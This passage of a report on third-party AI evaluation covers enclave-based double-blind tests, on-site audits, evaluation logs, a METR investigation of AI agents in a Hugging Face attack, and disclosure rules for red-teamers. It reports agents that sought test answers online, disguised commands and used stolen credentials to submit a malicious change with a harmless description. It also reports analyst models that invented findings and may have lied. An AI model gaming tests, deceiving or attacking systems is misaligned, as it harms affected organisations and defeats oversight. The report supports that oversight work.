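OpenMined tried an early version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset, according to Trask and colleagues. In August 2026 Google announced the first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects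 such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private questions about harmful content. The paper explains the method but does not report how Gemini scored.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, states that Google cannot see the evaluators' questions. The technical paper qualifies this claim. Some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite with open-source parts, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its hash. Google's own services signed and verified the report the evaluators relied on.

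An enclave normally protects its users if the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against them and the chip's unpublished low-level software is sound. In this pilot the cloud company, Google, was also the developer under test, so AVERI had to trust Google more than "double-blind" suggests, though less than if it had sent its questions in plain text. All 30 of the paper's authors came from participating organisations, and half worked at Google, so an independent security test would be valuable. *Attestable Audits* (2025) notes several known kinds of attack on enclaves.

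A measurement also identifies the software but does not necessarily show that the tested model is the one customers use, so a developer could load a more cautious version for the test. To rule this out, the evaluator would need a hash of the public product's weights that does not depend on the developer's word.

Outsiders who can only question a model inside an enclave are still running a black-box test. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the think tank Pour Demain tried to go further by reading a large model's internal calculations as it ran in an enclave. Enclave protection made this work about a third slower, compared with the usual 5–7%, because the software had to send the model's instructions one at a time to copy out the internal values, and the enclave encrypts every exchange between the processors. McCann-Sayles and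 Verma's company sells the enclave service, but they explain the slowdown openly and think better software could reduce it.

The harder problem is deciding what information evaluators can take out. Casper and colleagues warn that some of a model's internal values, combined with others, could let someone reconstruct its weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard set of signals that evaluators may read and a limit on how much information they can take out. The main obstacle may not be technical, since Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

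### Working on the developer's premises

The third arrangement needs no new technology. The reviewer goes to the developer's office, uses its computers and leaves the material there. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 experts to inspect nuclear sites. They think auditors may leak less know-how than employees do, because rival companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

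An on-site reviewer can follow up a surprising result immediately, without waiting for someone to approve each piece of code. But the developer owns the machines, decides which files the reviewer can open and may be able to see what the reviewer searches for. Missing folders are hard to notice. Checking one set of records against another helps, as do interviews, because an employee may mention a test or a meeting that the files leave out.

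### Making test records readable

Reviewers who get good access still have to record their work so that others can check it. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for running AI tests. A test in Inspect has a set of questions, instructions for how the model will attempt them, and a scoring method. For each run, Inspect saves a log with the model's name and settings, the software versions, every message and action, the scores and any errors. A colleague can read the log in a viewer, rescore the answers by another method without rerunning the model, or repeat the whole test.

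UK AISI quotes a finding from earlier joint tests of AI agents that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Suppose two institutes give a model the same hacking tasks and report success rates of 40% and 55%. Their logs might show that one allowed ten attempts per task and the other thirty. Reuel and colleagues found that most scores are published without such settings. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department, ISED, asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust a result.

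A complete log also contains the test questions, so publishing it may spoil the test. Repeating a run with the same settings may give a different result, because models' answers vary and developers sometimes change the model offered under the same name.

Logs of AI agents can run to thousands of pages. Docent, a tool Transluce introduced in 2025, helps people search them. A reviewer uploads the transcripts and types a question, such as "Where did the agent try to find the answers instead of solving the task?" A language model reads each transcript and returns the passages that seem to match. The reviewer can then group similar passages and open the originals. A Princeton-led team used Docent for its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 comparison of AI agents, and found agents that had searched the internet for the test itself, which scores alone would not have shown. Docent can miss or misread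 passages, so a careful reviewer also reads a random sample of the transcripts that Docent did not select.

### Six days with too much to read

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one Redwood researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. The researchers used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

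OpenAI had planned a single visit. It invited the researchers back twice, partly because their drafts pointed out gaps in the data.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Maximum text their AI analysts could process |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the attack | 40 million tokens a minute |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | 180 million tokens a minute |
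| 15–16 August | About 1,300, after OpenAI added those that mentioned the agents' main message board | 400 million tokens a minute |

The researchers also had over 70,000 messages and files from the board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A one-million-token transcript has roughly 750,000 words and would take a person about 50 hours to read. Three people reading ten hours a day for the six days would have finished fewer than four.

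The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to analyst agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers checked what they could by hand. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, which the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had disguised their commands missed several cases.

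The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. Using another company's model might have reduced this worry, but OpenAI would have had to send its confidential transcripts outside the company or run that model internally.

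The researchers believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but the work would have been impossible in six days without AI. They checked the completeness of the data better than they checked its interpretation. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so the collection held a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

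METR's researchers interviewed nine OpenAI employees and could request more data, but could not search the company's systems themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report. METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected its judgement during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including what in a model's training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

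### Reporting faults without an agreement

Most people who find faults in AI systems have no contract with the developer. Some use tools built for ordinary users, such as WeAudit, and others notice a problem in daily use. Software security has an established routine for such outsiders, called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the company time to repair it, and then publishes. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to Black users may not be covered, because biased advice is not a security flaw in the usual sense.

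Companies' terms of use are a more immediate obstacle. Testing a chatbot's safeguards often means asking it for things the terms prohibit, so a researcher may lose the account or risk a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed two protections. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules. They would also stop suspending these researchers' accounts, with universities or other independent bodies helping to vouch for them. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

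Later that year, the US government declined to exempt generative AI research from the law against breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office thought the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

Longpre and other researchers extended the proposal in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which calls for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared centre to pass reports to every company affected. The form would record the system's version and the steps that trigger the flaw, because a developer needs both to reproduce it.

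Companies have adopted parts of these ideas, mostly to let selected people test for dangerous misuse. In 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many subjects. In 2025 OpenAI ran a similar contest on biological risks for approved applicants, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes pay for useful work, but they offer no way to report that a model misreads a dialect or gives disabled people worse advice.

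Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who follow certain rules when studying the companies' riskiest models after release. A company can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 working days. These commitments protect evaluators to whom a company has granted access, but not someone who finds a fault through an ordinary account.

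A fault in one company's model often appears in others, because developers use similar methods and data. Without a shared centre for reporting faults, a researcher who finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards on four companies' chatbots has to report it to each company separately, and one company's terms may forbid a test that another company would pay for.
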